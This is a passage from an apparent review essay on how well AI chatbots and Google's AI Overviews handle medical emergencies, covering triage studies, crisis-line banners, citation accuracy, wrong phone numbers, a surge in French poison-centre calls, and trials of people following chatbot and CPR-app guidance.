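Only one clinician, who was also one of the researchers, checked the scoring. The clinician reviewed 24 answers, chosen to include difficult ones, and gave 23 of them a safety rating, judging 20 safe. In 15 contested cases, the clinician's own triage recommendation fell within the original study's accepted range only six times. The clinician also doubted that an asthma patient who can still speak in full sentences after four doses of an inhaler must go to the emergency department.

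That doubt is reasonable for the version with symptoms only, where being seen within hours might be enough, but much less convincing for the version with raised carbon dioxide. There, the six models chose the emergency department in all 12 answers to the original prompt, while ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 13 of 16 responses. Both tests used the same prompt format, so the format can't explain the gap. The January version of ChatGPT Health, which ran on GPT-5-mini according to the study log, probably had a real weakness with this kind of patient.

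### Where the format takes effect

In a companion study, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 cases to two sizes of Gemma 3 and to Qwen3-8B, all small open-weight models that researchers can download and inspect. The team trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether the emergency department was an acceptable answer.

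While a model was processing the patient's story, the probe ranked a random emergency above a random non-emergency at least 95% of the time. Just before the model answered, that figure was about 87% for the smaller Gemma, 80% to 84% for the larger one, and close to 50%, or chance, for Qwen. The models had encoded the urgency of the case, but the probe could detect it less reliably by the time they answered.

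The signal faded about as much before a multiple-choice letter as before free text, so fading alone doesn't explain the effect of the format. A better clue comes from an analysis that was possible only for the larger Gemma. Just before a multiple-choice answer, the model's internal activity related mainly to the answer instructions, and less to the patient's condition, which ranked second.

The answer format affected accuracy differently even between the two sizes of Gemma. When the models were given patients' own words, asking for a letter instead of free text lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 72% to 55% and raised the larger model's from 72% to 82%. Changing which letter stood for which disposition brought the smaller model back to 70%, so part of its drop came from how the letters were assigned.

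The probe results have limits too. A model may not use information that a probe can find in it, and when the researchers altered the internal features linked to the format, at most 2 of the 60 answers changed. Most cases also had a near-copy in the probe's training data, with or without test results, which may have made the probe's task easier. But the results fit the evidence in an earlier section that larger models can rank patients by urgency well and still choose the wrong cut-off for sending them to hospital.

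### Does a longer conversation help?

OpenAI also claims that follow-up questions would improve the advice. In the replication, 37% of the free-text answers contained a question, and 60% made some of the advice depend on information the patient hadn't given. Scoring such an answer as final means judging the system before the patient has replied.

A longer conversation helps only if the model uses the new information. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in September with six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models read conversations between a hospital triage nurse and a patient and rated the urgency at five points as each conversation progressed. AI tools generated 425 of the conversations from real emergency department records, and two emergency clinicians wrote another 50.

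The researchers scored agreement with the correct level on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. With the complete hospital record, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.70 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.59. Every model scored lower with the conversations, and reading more of them did not significantly improve the scores.

The models' answers depended largely on the opening complaint. Removing the first four turns, in which patients say why they have come, changed the models' scores, but removing later parts made almost no difference.

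In another experiment, the models could wait for more information before deciding. Most decided in the first half of the conversation, while three emergency clinicians tended to wait until later. On the same 50 conversations, the clinicians scored about 0.9. The best model, the larger of two Gemma 4 models, scored 0.30, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.28.

When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to list warning signs from the rest of the conversation, they listed more in the most urgent cases than in the least urgent ones, so they had not simply overlooked the later details. But the four open-weight models assigned less probability to the correct urgency level as the conversation went on.

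A chatbot with this problem would poorly serve a woman who first reports stomach pain and mentions three messages later that her period is late. It might ask the right question but keep its initial assessment despite her answer.

The study doesn't show that chatbots behave this way with the public. A nurse asked the questions, the patients were already in hospital, and the five-level scale was for deciding who sees a doctor first. The models' extended reasoning was off in the main runs, but turning it on gave at most minor gains. The clinicians' scores are suspiciously high for such a difficult task, which suggests that the simulated conversations gave clearer clues than real patients do. If so, it is more worrying that the models missed them.

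Another approach is to use software that waits to decide until it has enough information. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested 16 decision models, which assign a probability to each disposition instead of writing an answer. The best one ranked a random emergency above a random non-emergency 87% of the time, using basic details, the main complaints, risk factors and answers about warning signs. With a 5% error margin, it could decide for about half of the users whether they had an emergency. The rest would need to answer more questions.

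### Psychiatric emergencies

The systems did better with psychiatric emergencies, at least when the message contained all the information they needed. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested 15 chatbots, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 112 psychiatric vignettes covering problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and drug withdrawal. In 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%), the chatbots under-triaged the case, each time advising an assessment within 24 to 48 hours.

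In 763 of their 786 errors, the chatbots recommended more urgent care than the case needed. They were right only 20% of the time about patients who needed an assessment within a week, and four chatbots got none of those cases right. The clinicians who rated the vignettes disagreed more often about cases in the middle of the scale, so some of these errors are debatable.

When the researchers asked for a one-sentence recommendation without defining the four levels, the chatbots recognised 96% of the emergencies, compared with 94% in the main test. Changing the answer format made little difference for these cases.

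In the cases they missed, the chatbots often identified that the person was deteriorating badly or could no longer keep themselves safe. They still recommended a slower response because there was no suicidal intent, violence or other obvious sign of an emergency. This resembles the asthma error, in which the absence of one dramatic symptom outweighed a dangerous trend.

The low miss rate may overstate how well the chatbots recognise emergencies. The messages had a median length of 564 words, and the researchers required each to contain every fact needed for triage. Someone in crisis may type a single line, or describe a grand plan or a conspiracy without mentioning their mental health. When the researchers used the clinicians' ratings to define emergencies, the miss rate rose to 8.1%. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft.

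### The suicide-crisis banner

ChatGPT Health had a separate safeguard for suicidal users, a "Help is available" banner with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. They ran each scenario in all 16 variants, both with and without medical test results, and the banner appeared in 41 of the 224 responses.

| Suicidal thoughts | Scenarios | Responses with the banner |
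|---|---|---|
| Active, with a method in mind | 3 | 16 of 96 |
| Active, with no method in mind | 3 | 23 of 96 |
| Passive, such as wishing not to wake up | 1 | 2 of 32 |

Mount Sinai describes the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk" because they appeared more reliably for some patients with no method in mind than for others who had one. The table only weakly supports this. The difference between the first two rows is small, all 23 responses in the second row came from one scenario, and the banner was rarest for passive thoughts.

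The evidence that the banner was unpredictable is clearer. In one scenario, a patient had thought of a method of suicide, and the banner appeared all 16 times. When the same message included normal laboratory results, it never appeared. Those results do not show whether someone is about to take an overdose, so this is a serious fault whatever the overall pattern.

An answer can be safe even if the banner is missing. In the main test, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in only 1 of 64 responses to psychiatric cases that had one correct answer. But a person in crisis may not read a long reply, and a link to a crisis line is easier to act on. According to Medical Economics, OpenAI has disclosed that more than a million people a week send ChatGPT messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

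### Which emergencies the systems catch

Evidence suggests chatbots usually recognise an emergency when the message contains a classic warning sign, even if the user doesn't know what it means. A drooping face, a swelling throat after a sting, or a fever with a stiff neck would probably be enough. The six models in the replication also recognised ketoacidosis every time they had the test results, in every format.

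AI systems are less reliable when the patient is still fairly well but could soon get worse. The asthma patient who reported only symptoms was the hardest case in every format. Across all 60 vignettes, the free-text answers in the replication were right 85% of the time when the message included measurements and 73% when it didn't.

OpenEvidence, a search-based tool for physicians, showed the same weakness. *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the ChatGPT Health vignettes. Weilnhammer and colleagues report that the tool under-triaged 25% of the emergencies described without measurements and none of those described with them. Most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom at home don't give measurements.

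The newest general chatbot in these tests is GPT-5.5, so later ones may do better. There are no results for many emergencies, even from older chatbots. The 39 scenarios used to test ChatGPT Health include no heart attack in progress or ectopic pregnancy, and Mount Sinai still plans to study children's care and languages other than English.

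## What does searching the web add, and what can go wrong?

A system that recognises an emergency still needs correct instructions and a working phone number. It can produce both from the model's training, or it can search the web before answering. Most of the research on how well web search works for this concerns Google, which reports that more than two billion people now see its AI Overviews.

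### What a search adds and costs

Searching can find advice newer than the model's training data. For example, the American Heart Association changed its choking instructions in 2025 to include back blows, and a model trained before then can include the change only if it finds it on a web page. Searching also helps with facts too local or changeable to leave to the model's memory, such as the number of the nearest poison centre or whether the local emergency service accepts text messages. It also gives the user a page to check. A bystander doing chest compressions won't have time to open it, but the parent of a child who has eaten a berry and seems well may.

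Even a short search can harm the patient by delaying the first instruction. If survival from cardiac arrest falls by 7% to 10% for each minute without CPR, a ten-second search lowers the patient's chance of survival by between 1% and 2%. A system can avoid most of that loss by showing "Call 999 now" before it starts searching.

Searching also creates more opportunities for error, and small error rates at each step add up. Suppose a system has to pick a reliable page, make sure it is current and applies to the user's country, keep its warnings, describe it accurately and give the right phone number. If it gets each of these right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all five right only 77% of the time (0.95 to the fifth power). The 95% is invented, and a good model will sometimes notice that a page is wrong. A model answering from memory can also forget a warning or give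 an outdated phone number.

### Choosing a poor page

*AI Overviews*, a Google post from May 2024, explains one way that a bad page can end up in an answer. People searched for how many rocks they should eat, a question that hardly any pages discuss seriously, and the AI Overview drew on a satirical article that a geology software company had republished. Google calls a topic with so little good material a "data void", and wrote that it had since limited the use of satire and posts by ordinary users.

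For some emergencies, a web search finds little reliable information. There are no studies of choking while alone, for example, so an answer about it may rest on whatever advice has spread most widely.

Audits since 2024 disagree about how good the sources are. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) put 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care to Google from a New York address in April 2025. Nearly half of the citations to Google's most-cited sites went to those of low or medium credibility. The medium group includes Wikipedia, charities and commercial health sites, so many of those pages may have been sound.

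Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) reported a more favourable result in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, a study of 55,393 trending searches run in the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026. On health searches, 11% of the AI Overviews' citations led to social media and forums, compared with 22% of ordinary first-page results. The cited sites also scored higher for credibility, but the scale rates news sites and does not measure medical accuracy.

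Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, which covers both AI Overviews and Google's conversational AI Mode, reports a much higher share from social media and forums, at 29% of more than 2,100 citations. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap. Common Sense Media's testers used accounts set up for children and typed many personal messages about mental health, while half of Xu and colleagues' searches were about sport. For someone deciding whether to scroll past the summary, Xu and colleagues' comparison with the ordinary results is more useful, and it favours the AI Overview.

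### A good page for somewhere else

A page can be accurate and still be wrong for the user, because first-aid advice differs between countries and changes over time. *Dr. Google’s Advice on First Aid* (Birkun and Gautam, 2023) shows how easily this happens. Before AI Overviews, Google answered many questions with a featured snippet, a passage that its software copied from a single web page and placed above the other results. Birkun and Gautam tested these snippets between 28 December 2022 and 9 January 2023.

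Researchers set the search region to the United Kingdom and ran ten Google queries on what to do or how to help with bleeding, chest pain, choking, a seizure and someone not breathing. Google returned 98 results, including the answers under "People also ask". Only 27 were distinct answers that gave first-aid advice for an adult with the problem in the query.

Of the 27 pages behind those answers, 22 listed an emergency number. Fourteen listed the American 911, seven listed the British 999, and one listed 111, New Zealand's emergency number. In Britain, 111 is the NHS line for problems that are not life-threatening, so someone calling it about a dying patient would reach the wrong service.

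An out-of-date page is harder to spot than one from another country. Software can often infer the country from a page's web address, but an undated page with old choking instructions looks much like a current one.

### Lost and reversed warnings

The snippets also left out much of what the pages contained. Although 22 of the 27 pages gave an emergency number, only three of the 27 snippets told the user to call for help, and all three gave 911. On average, each checklist instruction appeared in full in 19.5% of the snippets about seizures, and no snippet about choking included any instruction in full.

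Eighteen answers included advice that was either harmful, such as baking soda for chest pain, or unsuitable for an untrained helper. Birkun and Gautam counted tourniquets and rescue breaths as unsuitable, so some of the 18 were much worse than others. They think the software failed because it copied the one passage closest to the query instead of selecting steps from the whole page. A language model can combine several passages, so these figures shouldn't be applied to today's AI Overviews.

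A summary can also repeat an instruction but omit its condition. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Google answered a UK search about self-isolation by saying that people who tested negative could stop isolating. Business Insider's *Google offered snippets of incorrect guidance to UK users on self-isolating* reports that the government's page applied this only to people who were isolating because of symptoms. People exposed to the virus had to stay at home even after a negative test. The equivalent error in first aid would be to recommend the recovery position without saying that it is only for people who are breathing normally.

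In the worst case, the summary reverses the source's advice. In October 2021, Google's highlighted answer on what to do after a seizure included holding the person down, putting something in their mouth and giving mouth-to-mouth breaths during the seizure. The text came from a University of Utah Health page, which listed these as things not to do. One item in Google's answer kept the page's explanation that the action could injure the teeth or jaw. PhoneArena's *10-year old girl might have died had she followed Alexa's recommendation* notes that The Verge confirmed the answer at the time, and *NevIR* (2023), a paper on how search systems handle negation, reproduces a screenshot.

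The error probably arose because the "do not" was in a heading and the software copied only the list below it. *First Aid for Seizures*, from the CDC, the American public health agency, avoids this problem by starting each item with "Don't", so software that copies any one of those lines also copies the warning.

Modern language models should be less prone to this mistake, and Hu and colleagues found some reassuring evidence. They reworded questions to ask whether something was safe, to ask whether it was unsafe, or to ask about it without suggesting either. Google produced an AI Overview for all three wordings of 118 questions, and the answers showed no sign of leaning towards what the question implied.

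Their audit also shows that answers still lose the conditions attached to advice. Google showed both an AI Overview and a featured snippet on 322 results pages, and the two conflicted on 32% of them. Direct contradictions, such as "safe" against "unsafe", appeared on only 2% of the pages. The numbers didn't match on 19%, for example on how long a baby's acne lasts. The answers on the other 12% differed on points such as how serious a risk was or whether the advice depended on the baby's age. The two conflicted on 41% of pages for a reader who looked only at the highlighted words, as a frightened person might.

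Hu and colleagues did not check the answers against medical guidelines, so when answers conflict, we know that at least one was wrong or incomplete, but not which one. Most of the questions they describe were also about everyday matters, not emergencies.

### Citations that do not support the claim

Google claimed in a 2024 post that AI Overviews generally don't make things up, because they show only information that top web results support. Xu and colleagues tested this by splitting 7,491 AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and comparing each with the pages its overview cited.

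| What the cited pages did | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Supported the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Supported it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Did not mention it | 7.0% |
| Contradicted it | 2.7% |
| Disagreed with one another | 1.4% |

The last three rows add up to the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues call unsupported. Because an overview contained about 13 claims on average, only 42% of overviews had support for every claim.

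Health had the highest share of supported claims of any topic, at 94.8%, but that figure comes from just 278 searches, of which 74 produced an AI Overview. The overall share of unsupported claims may also be lower than 11.0%, because the researchers could not read the social media pages that some overviews cited. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, checked the claims, and human reviewers agreed with it on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

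The credibility of the cited sites was barely correlated with how faithfully the claims reflected their pages, so a system could retrieve the resuscitation council's own page and still misreport it.

The measure also doesn't account for omissions, which matter a great deal in an emergency. It checks only the claims an overview makes, so an answer about choking that gave three correct steps but never mentioned calling an ambulance would score 100%.

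Other AI search products may do worse. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of several models with web access, in which 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited.

### Wrong numbers

A phone number is the most important detail for a system to get right, because one wrong digit makes the number useless. The clearest recent errors involve crisis lines, including the eating-disorder helpline that closed in 2023. Common Sense Media found that Google's AI sometimes gave a wrong number for the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which helps people whose intimate images were shared without their consent. It also offered British and Australian organisations to users in California.

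Opening hours matter too. The eating-disorder helpline that Common Sense Media recommends instead is open only on weekdays, from 9am to 7pm Eastern time. A teenager who rings it on a Saturday night will get no help, even though the number is correct.

A call to the wrong country's ambulance number may still go through, since many mobile phones treat both 911 and 112 as emergency calls wherever they are. Poison centres and crisis lines don't have this fallback. Even a system with the right list of numbers can choose the wrong one if it relies on the user's location, as with the daughter in San Francisco who asked about her mother in Indonesia. Asking where the patient is would solve this, as long as the question didn't delay the rest of the answer.

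### The right number for too many people

Even a correct phone number can do harm if the system gives it to people who don't need it. *«Manger du moisi, c’est grave?»* (2026), an AFP report published by Noovo Info, describes a rise in calls to French poison centres after Google launched AI Overviews in France on 23 July 2026. Calls to the Paris centre at times more than doubled. In July and August, calls rose by 78% in Marseille, 51% in Bordeaux, 33% in Lyon and 22% in Toulouse, and the increase in Marseille later reached 140%.

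Callers asked whether they could eat a yoghurt a day past its date, or a salad that had had a slug in it. The head of the Paris centre reported that at least half of callers said they had consulted Google, ChatGPT or something similar. Some apologised for ringing about something that seemed trivial, but said the AI had frightened them and given them the number.

The Marseille centre gets about 40 calls an hour between 6.30pm and 10pm, and one person covers the night. Hospital doctors use the same line when a patient in a coma urgently needs an antidote. The head of the centre warns that waiting could have serious consequences for such patients, though the report doesn't describe a case in which it did.

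The figures have no comparison group, and the centres have asked the government for an extra €2 million a year, which gives them some incentive to stress the problem. But the timing and the callers' explanations make AI the most likely cause of much of the increase. This is over-triage on a national scale, and it harms the people who really have been poisoned.

The centres are considering a recorded greeting that asks callers without symptoms to ring back in office hours. That would be risky for paracetamol, because a dangerous overdose may cause few symptoms on the first day. It would be safer for the AI to tell people, before they ring, that the yoghurt needs no call and that an overdose needs one even if they feel well. One doctor wrote to Google, Mistral and the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude to ask for better answers, but had received no reply by late November.

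### The Guardian's findings and the hidden disclaimer

In January 2026, Google removed its AI Overviews for two searches about the normal range of liver blood tests. The Guardian had found that the overviews gave many numbers with little context and did not account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Someone with liver disease might think their result was normal and put off seeing a doctor. According to Search Engine Journal, the Guardian also found an overview that wrongly listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, and summaries on psychosis and eating disorders that the charity Mind called "very dangerous advice".

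Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) reports Google's reply that its clinicians had reviewed the examples, that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate", and that high-quality websites supported it. This leaves part of the complaint unanswered, because every number in a liver-test summary can match its source and still mislead a reader whose normal range is different.

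The withdrawal was also narrow at first. Attack of the Fanboy reports that "lft reference range", a shorter version of the same query, still produced an AI Overview until Google apparently removed that too. People can describe an emergency in far more ways than they can ask about a blood test, so blocking individual searches would miss most emergency queries.

A month later, the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews showed no warning with the medical advice that users saw first (republished in the Irish Examiner as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*). Users had to click "Show more" and read to the very end to find a disclaimer, in smaller and lighter type, telling them to consult a professional and that the AI might make mistakes. Google did not deny that the disclaimer was placed there, but replied that the overviews often recommend medical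 attention in the text itself when appropriate.

Hu and colleagues found a recommendation to see a doctor in 11% of the AI Overviews they audited and 7% of the featured snippets. Many of their questions didn't call for a doctor, so the right figure is below 100%, but nobody has established what it should be.

A more prominent disclaimer would do little for someone in an emergency. A man whose wife's face is drooping needs to be told to ring for an ambulance. "Consult a professional" doesn't give him that instruction, and it takes up space at the top of the answer where the instruction should be. The next section covers how disclaimers affect readers in general.

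### What Google shows instead

For some searches, Google shows a fixed panel of text, videos or phone numbers that people chose in advance. Google's *Elevating first aid information in Canada on YouTube search* describes one for first aid. When Canadians search YouTube for choking, bleeding, heart attack, stroke, seizure or opioid overdose, a row of videos from health organisations appears at the top of the results.

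Google's ordinary search can show a box with sources of support for suicidal thoughts and other crises. Google also tells people who may be having a medical emergency to call their doctor or local emergency number immediately, but this advice is on a help page that few of them will open.

Google also generates some AI Overviews that it doesn't show. Hu and colleagues found 157 of them hidden in the code of the results pages. Sixteen per cent of the hidden overviews had little to do with the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones. Many of the hidden ones also contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Google's filtering therefore seems to work at least in part.

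### When a fixed panel or no AI answer is better

A fixed panel is usually the better choice for a named emergency. The steps for a choking adult are the same for nearly everyone in a country, so experts can check them once and the panel can appear without waiting for a search or for the model to write. Its phone number can come from a maintained list. Text suits the panel better than video, because a helper has to watch a video in order and at the video's pace. Birkun and Gautam ignored any video longer than a minute because they assumed nobody would sit through it in an emergency.

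The panel should also replace the generated instructions rather than appear above them. Otherwise the user may have to choose between two conflicting answers. Hu and colleagues found that the AI Overview and the snippet conflicted on a third of the pages that had both.

A crisis panel helps only if the search triggers it. In Common Sense Media's tests, "I cant stop using even when I want to" brought up the panel. A message from someone who was trying to quit and felt itchy, sick and shaky, which can be signs of dangerous withdrawal, produced no AI Overview, and AI Mode returned only a list of links.

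AI Overviews also responded to 71% of explicit statements about suicide and about half of the indirect ones. AI Mode did much better, giving a hotline or medical referral in 96% of the cases involving suicidal thoughts. Google has since told Common Sense Media that it made changes to address some of the prompts. The difference between the two products suggests that a capable language model should decide whether the user is in danger and a fixed panel should supply the response.

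Withholding an AI answer is safe only if the rest of the page is safe. When a tester wrote "I feel like I am a burden to my family", AI Mode returned links that included forums where people discuss suicidal thoughts. After Google withdrew the liver-test overviews, users saw short extracts from ordinary results. The same kind of feature had once reversed the advice on seizures. A company that removes the AI answer for an emergency should therefore also choose what replaces it.

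Referrals can do harm when people who are in no danger ring a service with few staff, as the French poison centres show. Common Sense Media argues that offering crisis resources to someone who doesn't need them causes no harm, which is probably true of a box that the user can ignore. A panel can limit unnecessary calls by listing who should ring, but a suicide line should welcome anyone who is unsure.

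The model still has to write answers for emergencies that no panel covers, such as a cobra bite in Leeds or a severe burn in a village without an ambulance, but the system can take the phone number from a maintained list.

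## What happens when people act on the answers?

A correct answer can still fail to help. The user may misread it, or understand it but be unable to follow it, for example because they can't move a heavy husband from the bed to the floor. Most researchers who study this use invented scenarios or manikins, because they can't experiment on people in real emergencies.

### A randomised study of 1,298 people

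*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help ordinary people judge symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), and agreed whether each called for self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, A&E or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

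The 1,298 participants, all UK adults, each worked through up to two scenarios as if they were the patient. They chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

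The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, the last of which searched the web before answering. Participants used them between August and October 2024, so all three were more than two years old by December 2026. The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios directly.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right disposition, working alone |
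|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 66% | 65% |
| Llama 3 | 99% | 67% | 49% |
| Command R+ | 91% | 73% | 56% |

People using the models did much worse than the models alone. In every chatbot group, fewer than 34.5% of the final answers named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% gave the right disposition. The control group chose the right disposition about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

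The drop in naming conditions, from about 95% to a third, probably overstates the loss. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, which favors long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The disposition matters far more in an emergency, and the gap in choosing it correctly was smaller. For Llama 3, that gap could have been due to chance. The models working alone also chose the wrong disposition 44% of the time, so many people would have received bad advice even with perfect communication.

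### Where the conversations broke down

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model.

The models also made mistakes that had nothing to do with missing facts. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model advised someone in Britain to call part of an American phone number and then Australia's emergency number.

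Participants often left the right condition out of their final answer even when a model had mentioned it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. The conditions participants finally listed were correct 39% of the time, which is only slightly better, so participants were poor at picking out the good suggestions. One justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

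In *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, Ranji, a physician at the University of California San Francisco, concludes that patients should not use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage. The study supports this advice better for diagnosis than for triage, since people who relied on search engines and the NHS website were no better than chatbot users at choosing the level of care.

Newer models may ask better questions, but only a test with real people can confirm that this helps. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients chose the right disposition 57% of the time, compared with 43% for human participants. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, the simulated patients were either always right or always wrong, while human participants' results varied much more.

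The human participants weren't ill or frightened, and they were paid £2.25 each. Real patients know their symptoms better than someone reading about them in a paragraph, but fear may make patients worse at describing their symptoms.

### Helpers guided by an app or a voice

In a cardiac arrest, the helper has to physically carry out the instructions. The checklist scores that UC San Diego reported for ChatCPR cover only the instructions themselves. *Artificial intelligence as a virtual dispatcher* (Bánfai, Betlehem and Bánfai-Csonka, 2025) covers the use of AI as decision support for lay responders in simulated cardiac arrests. Other teams have tested simpler tools on manikins that measure each compression.

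In *Can a voice assistant help bystanders save lives?* (2022), Otero-Agra, Jorge-Soto and colleagues had 21 people with no life-support training follow a talking chatbot. It used voice recognition and a flowchart of questions to guide them through recognising a cardiac arrest and then giving two minutes of compressions. All 21 called 112, and 91% performed the whole sequence correctly.

The compressions were less good, with a median depth of 42 mm, short of the recommended 50 to 60 mm, and a median rate of 100 a minute, the bottom of the recommended range. Only 62% of participants put their hands in the right place, and a third achieved high-quality CPR. The whole process took a median of 158 seconds, and the researchers concluded that the chatbot needed to respond faster. The pilot had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot was better than a call handler or no help.

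A comparison of two non-AI CPR apps shows how much the design of the guidance can matter. In *Effectiveness of rescue Me CPR! smartphone app providing real-time guidance*, Marsh-Armstrong, Seng and colleagues (2023) randomly gave 40 untrained people either the team's own app, Rescue Me CPR!, or PG-CPR, then the most downloaded Android app of its kind in the United States. They compared both groups with 20 medical students with recent CPR certificates who used no app.

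| Group | Called 911 | Average time to first compression | Cycles of high-quality CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, PG-CPR | 70% | 86 seconds | 2.5% |
| Untrained, Rescue Me CPR! | 95% or 100% | 55 seconds | 50% |
| Certified students, no app | 95% or 100% | 34 seconds | 25% |

For the last two groups, the paper gives 100% in its summary but 95% in its results. PG-CPR users took about 42 seconds longer than the students to call. The researchers' app had a separate screen with instructions on what to ask for, and 90% of its users asked for a defibrillator, compared with half of the students and none of the PG-CPR users. The researchers had an obvious interest in their own app, and the two apps differed in too many ways to attribute the whole result to that screen.

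Everyone in the app groups walked in holding a phone with the right app already loaded. The 86 seconds doesn't include the time a person would need to find a general chatbot, type or speak the question and wait for the reply.

An app can also slow down people who already know what to do. *Effect of a smartphone application on dispatcher-assisted CPR and AED response* (Thepmanee, Papukdee and Klaiangthong, 2026) describes a Bangkok simulation in which 190 students with life-support training were randomly assigned to work with or without an emergency app. App users recognised the cardiac arrest about 8 seconds sooner but took longer to start compressions (121 seconds against 106). The researchers suspect that handling the app caused the delay, though they didn't test this. They also compared many outcomes, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, the patient would lose about 2%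 of their chance of survival, based on the estimate cited earlier.

### What holds people back on real calls

Simulations leave out most of what makes an emergency hard. *What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?* (Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) analysed 200 recorded calls to the Scottish Ambulance Service from 2019 and 2020 in which a call handler had recognised the cardiac arrest and given CPR instructions. Callers or people with them started CPR in 94% of calls, but the median time from recognition to the first compression was 151 seconds.

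Much of that time went on laying the patient flat. The sample reply about the collapsed father covers this step in one line, but on these calls it took a median of 40 seconds and in one case more than 11 minutes. The median was 136 seconds when the caller worried that the patient was too heavy, compared with 33 seconds when nobody raised this concern. After the call handler told them to begin CPR, callers took a median of another 50 seconds to start.

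Better instructions might shorten some of the delays. Callers who indicated that they didn't know how to do CPR took a median of 127 seconds to start after the instruction, compared with 49 seconds for the others. Callers who were afraid of doing harm took a median of 110 seconds, compared with 51 for those who weren't. These comparisons don't prove that the worries caused the delays, since a badly positioned patient could both worry a caller and slow them down. But it would be truthful to reassure callers about injuries, because compressions rarely hurt people who turn out not to be in cardiac arrest.

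Emotion was a barrier in about 45% of calls, and communication problems were a barrier in 48%. Some of these communication problems would affect an AI system just as much. For example, someone who has to put the phone down to follow an instruction can't read a text reply from across the room.

### Simpler instructions

Call handlers can reduce some of this strain by changing their wording. In *Reducing cognitive load in dispatcher-assisted CPR*, Tippayanate, Phonkanya and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 42 Thai students with no CPR training to hear one of two scripts from a call handler during a simulated cardiac arrest. The standard national script had 21 steps, while the simplified one had 16 short, single-action commands, with emphasis on key words and brief encouragement such as "You can save this life—start now!"

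| | Standard script | Simplified script |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest recognised within 60 seconds | 48% | 90% |
| Median time to recognition | 74 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Median time to first compression | 260 seconds | 188 seconds |
| Median mental effort, from 1 to 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Compressions at least 5 cm deep | 0 of 21 people | 0 of 21 people |

The students found the simplified script easier to follow. The 72-second difference in time to the first compression would matter a great deal to a patient, but it wasn't statistically significant in such a small group. The wording also wasn't the only reason for the faster times, because the simplified script left out some safety questions and the address check, which a real call handler couldn't skip.

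Clearer wording didn't get anyone to press hard enough. Many students knelt too close to the manikin or put their hands too low, which a written reply can't detect. Most also stopped compressions whenever the call handler paused, even in a calm room with a manikin. A voice assistant that reads out the CPR steps and then goes silent might therefore cause a helper to stop soon after starting.

### Tone and disclaimers

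Companies often try to make medical answers safer by hedging them or adding a disclaimer. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) surveyed 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, in August 2025. Each read 15 AI-generated replies about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn or a child's high fever. The researchers judged ten of the replies accurate and five inaccurate. Some sounded confident and some tentative, and seven had a disclaimer.

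Accuracy had the largest effect on trust, which was about two points lower on a seven-point scale for inaccurate replies. But participants didn't catch every error. When a reply blamed the headache and disturbed vision on "probably just eye strain or dehydration", 36% thought it was accurate. For the inaccurate reply about chest pain, 27% thought it was accurate and another 31% were unsure.

Tentative wording barely changed how confident a reply sounded. Average confidence ratings ranged from 3.9 to 5.7 for tentative replies and from 4.0 to 5.8 for confident ones. Adding "probably" to a wrong answer may therefore do little to warn the reader.

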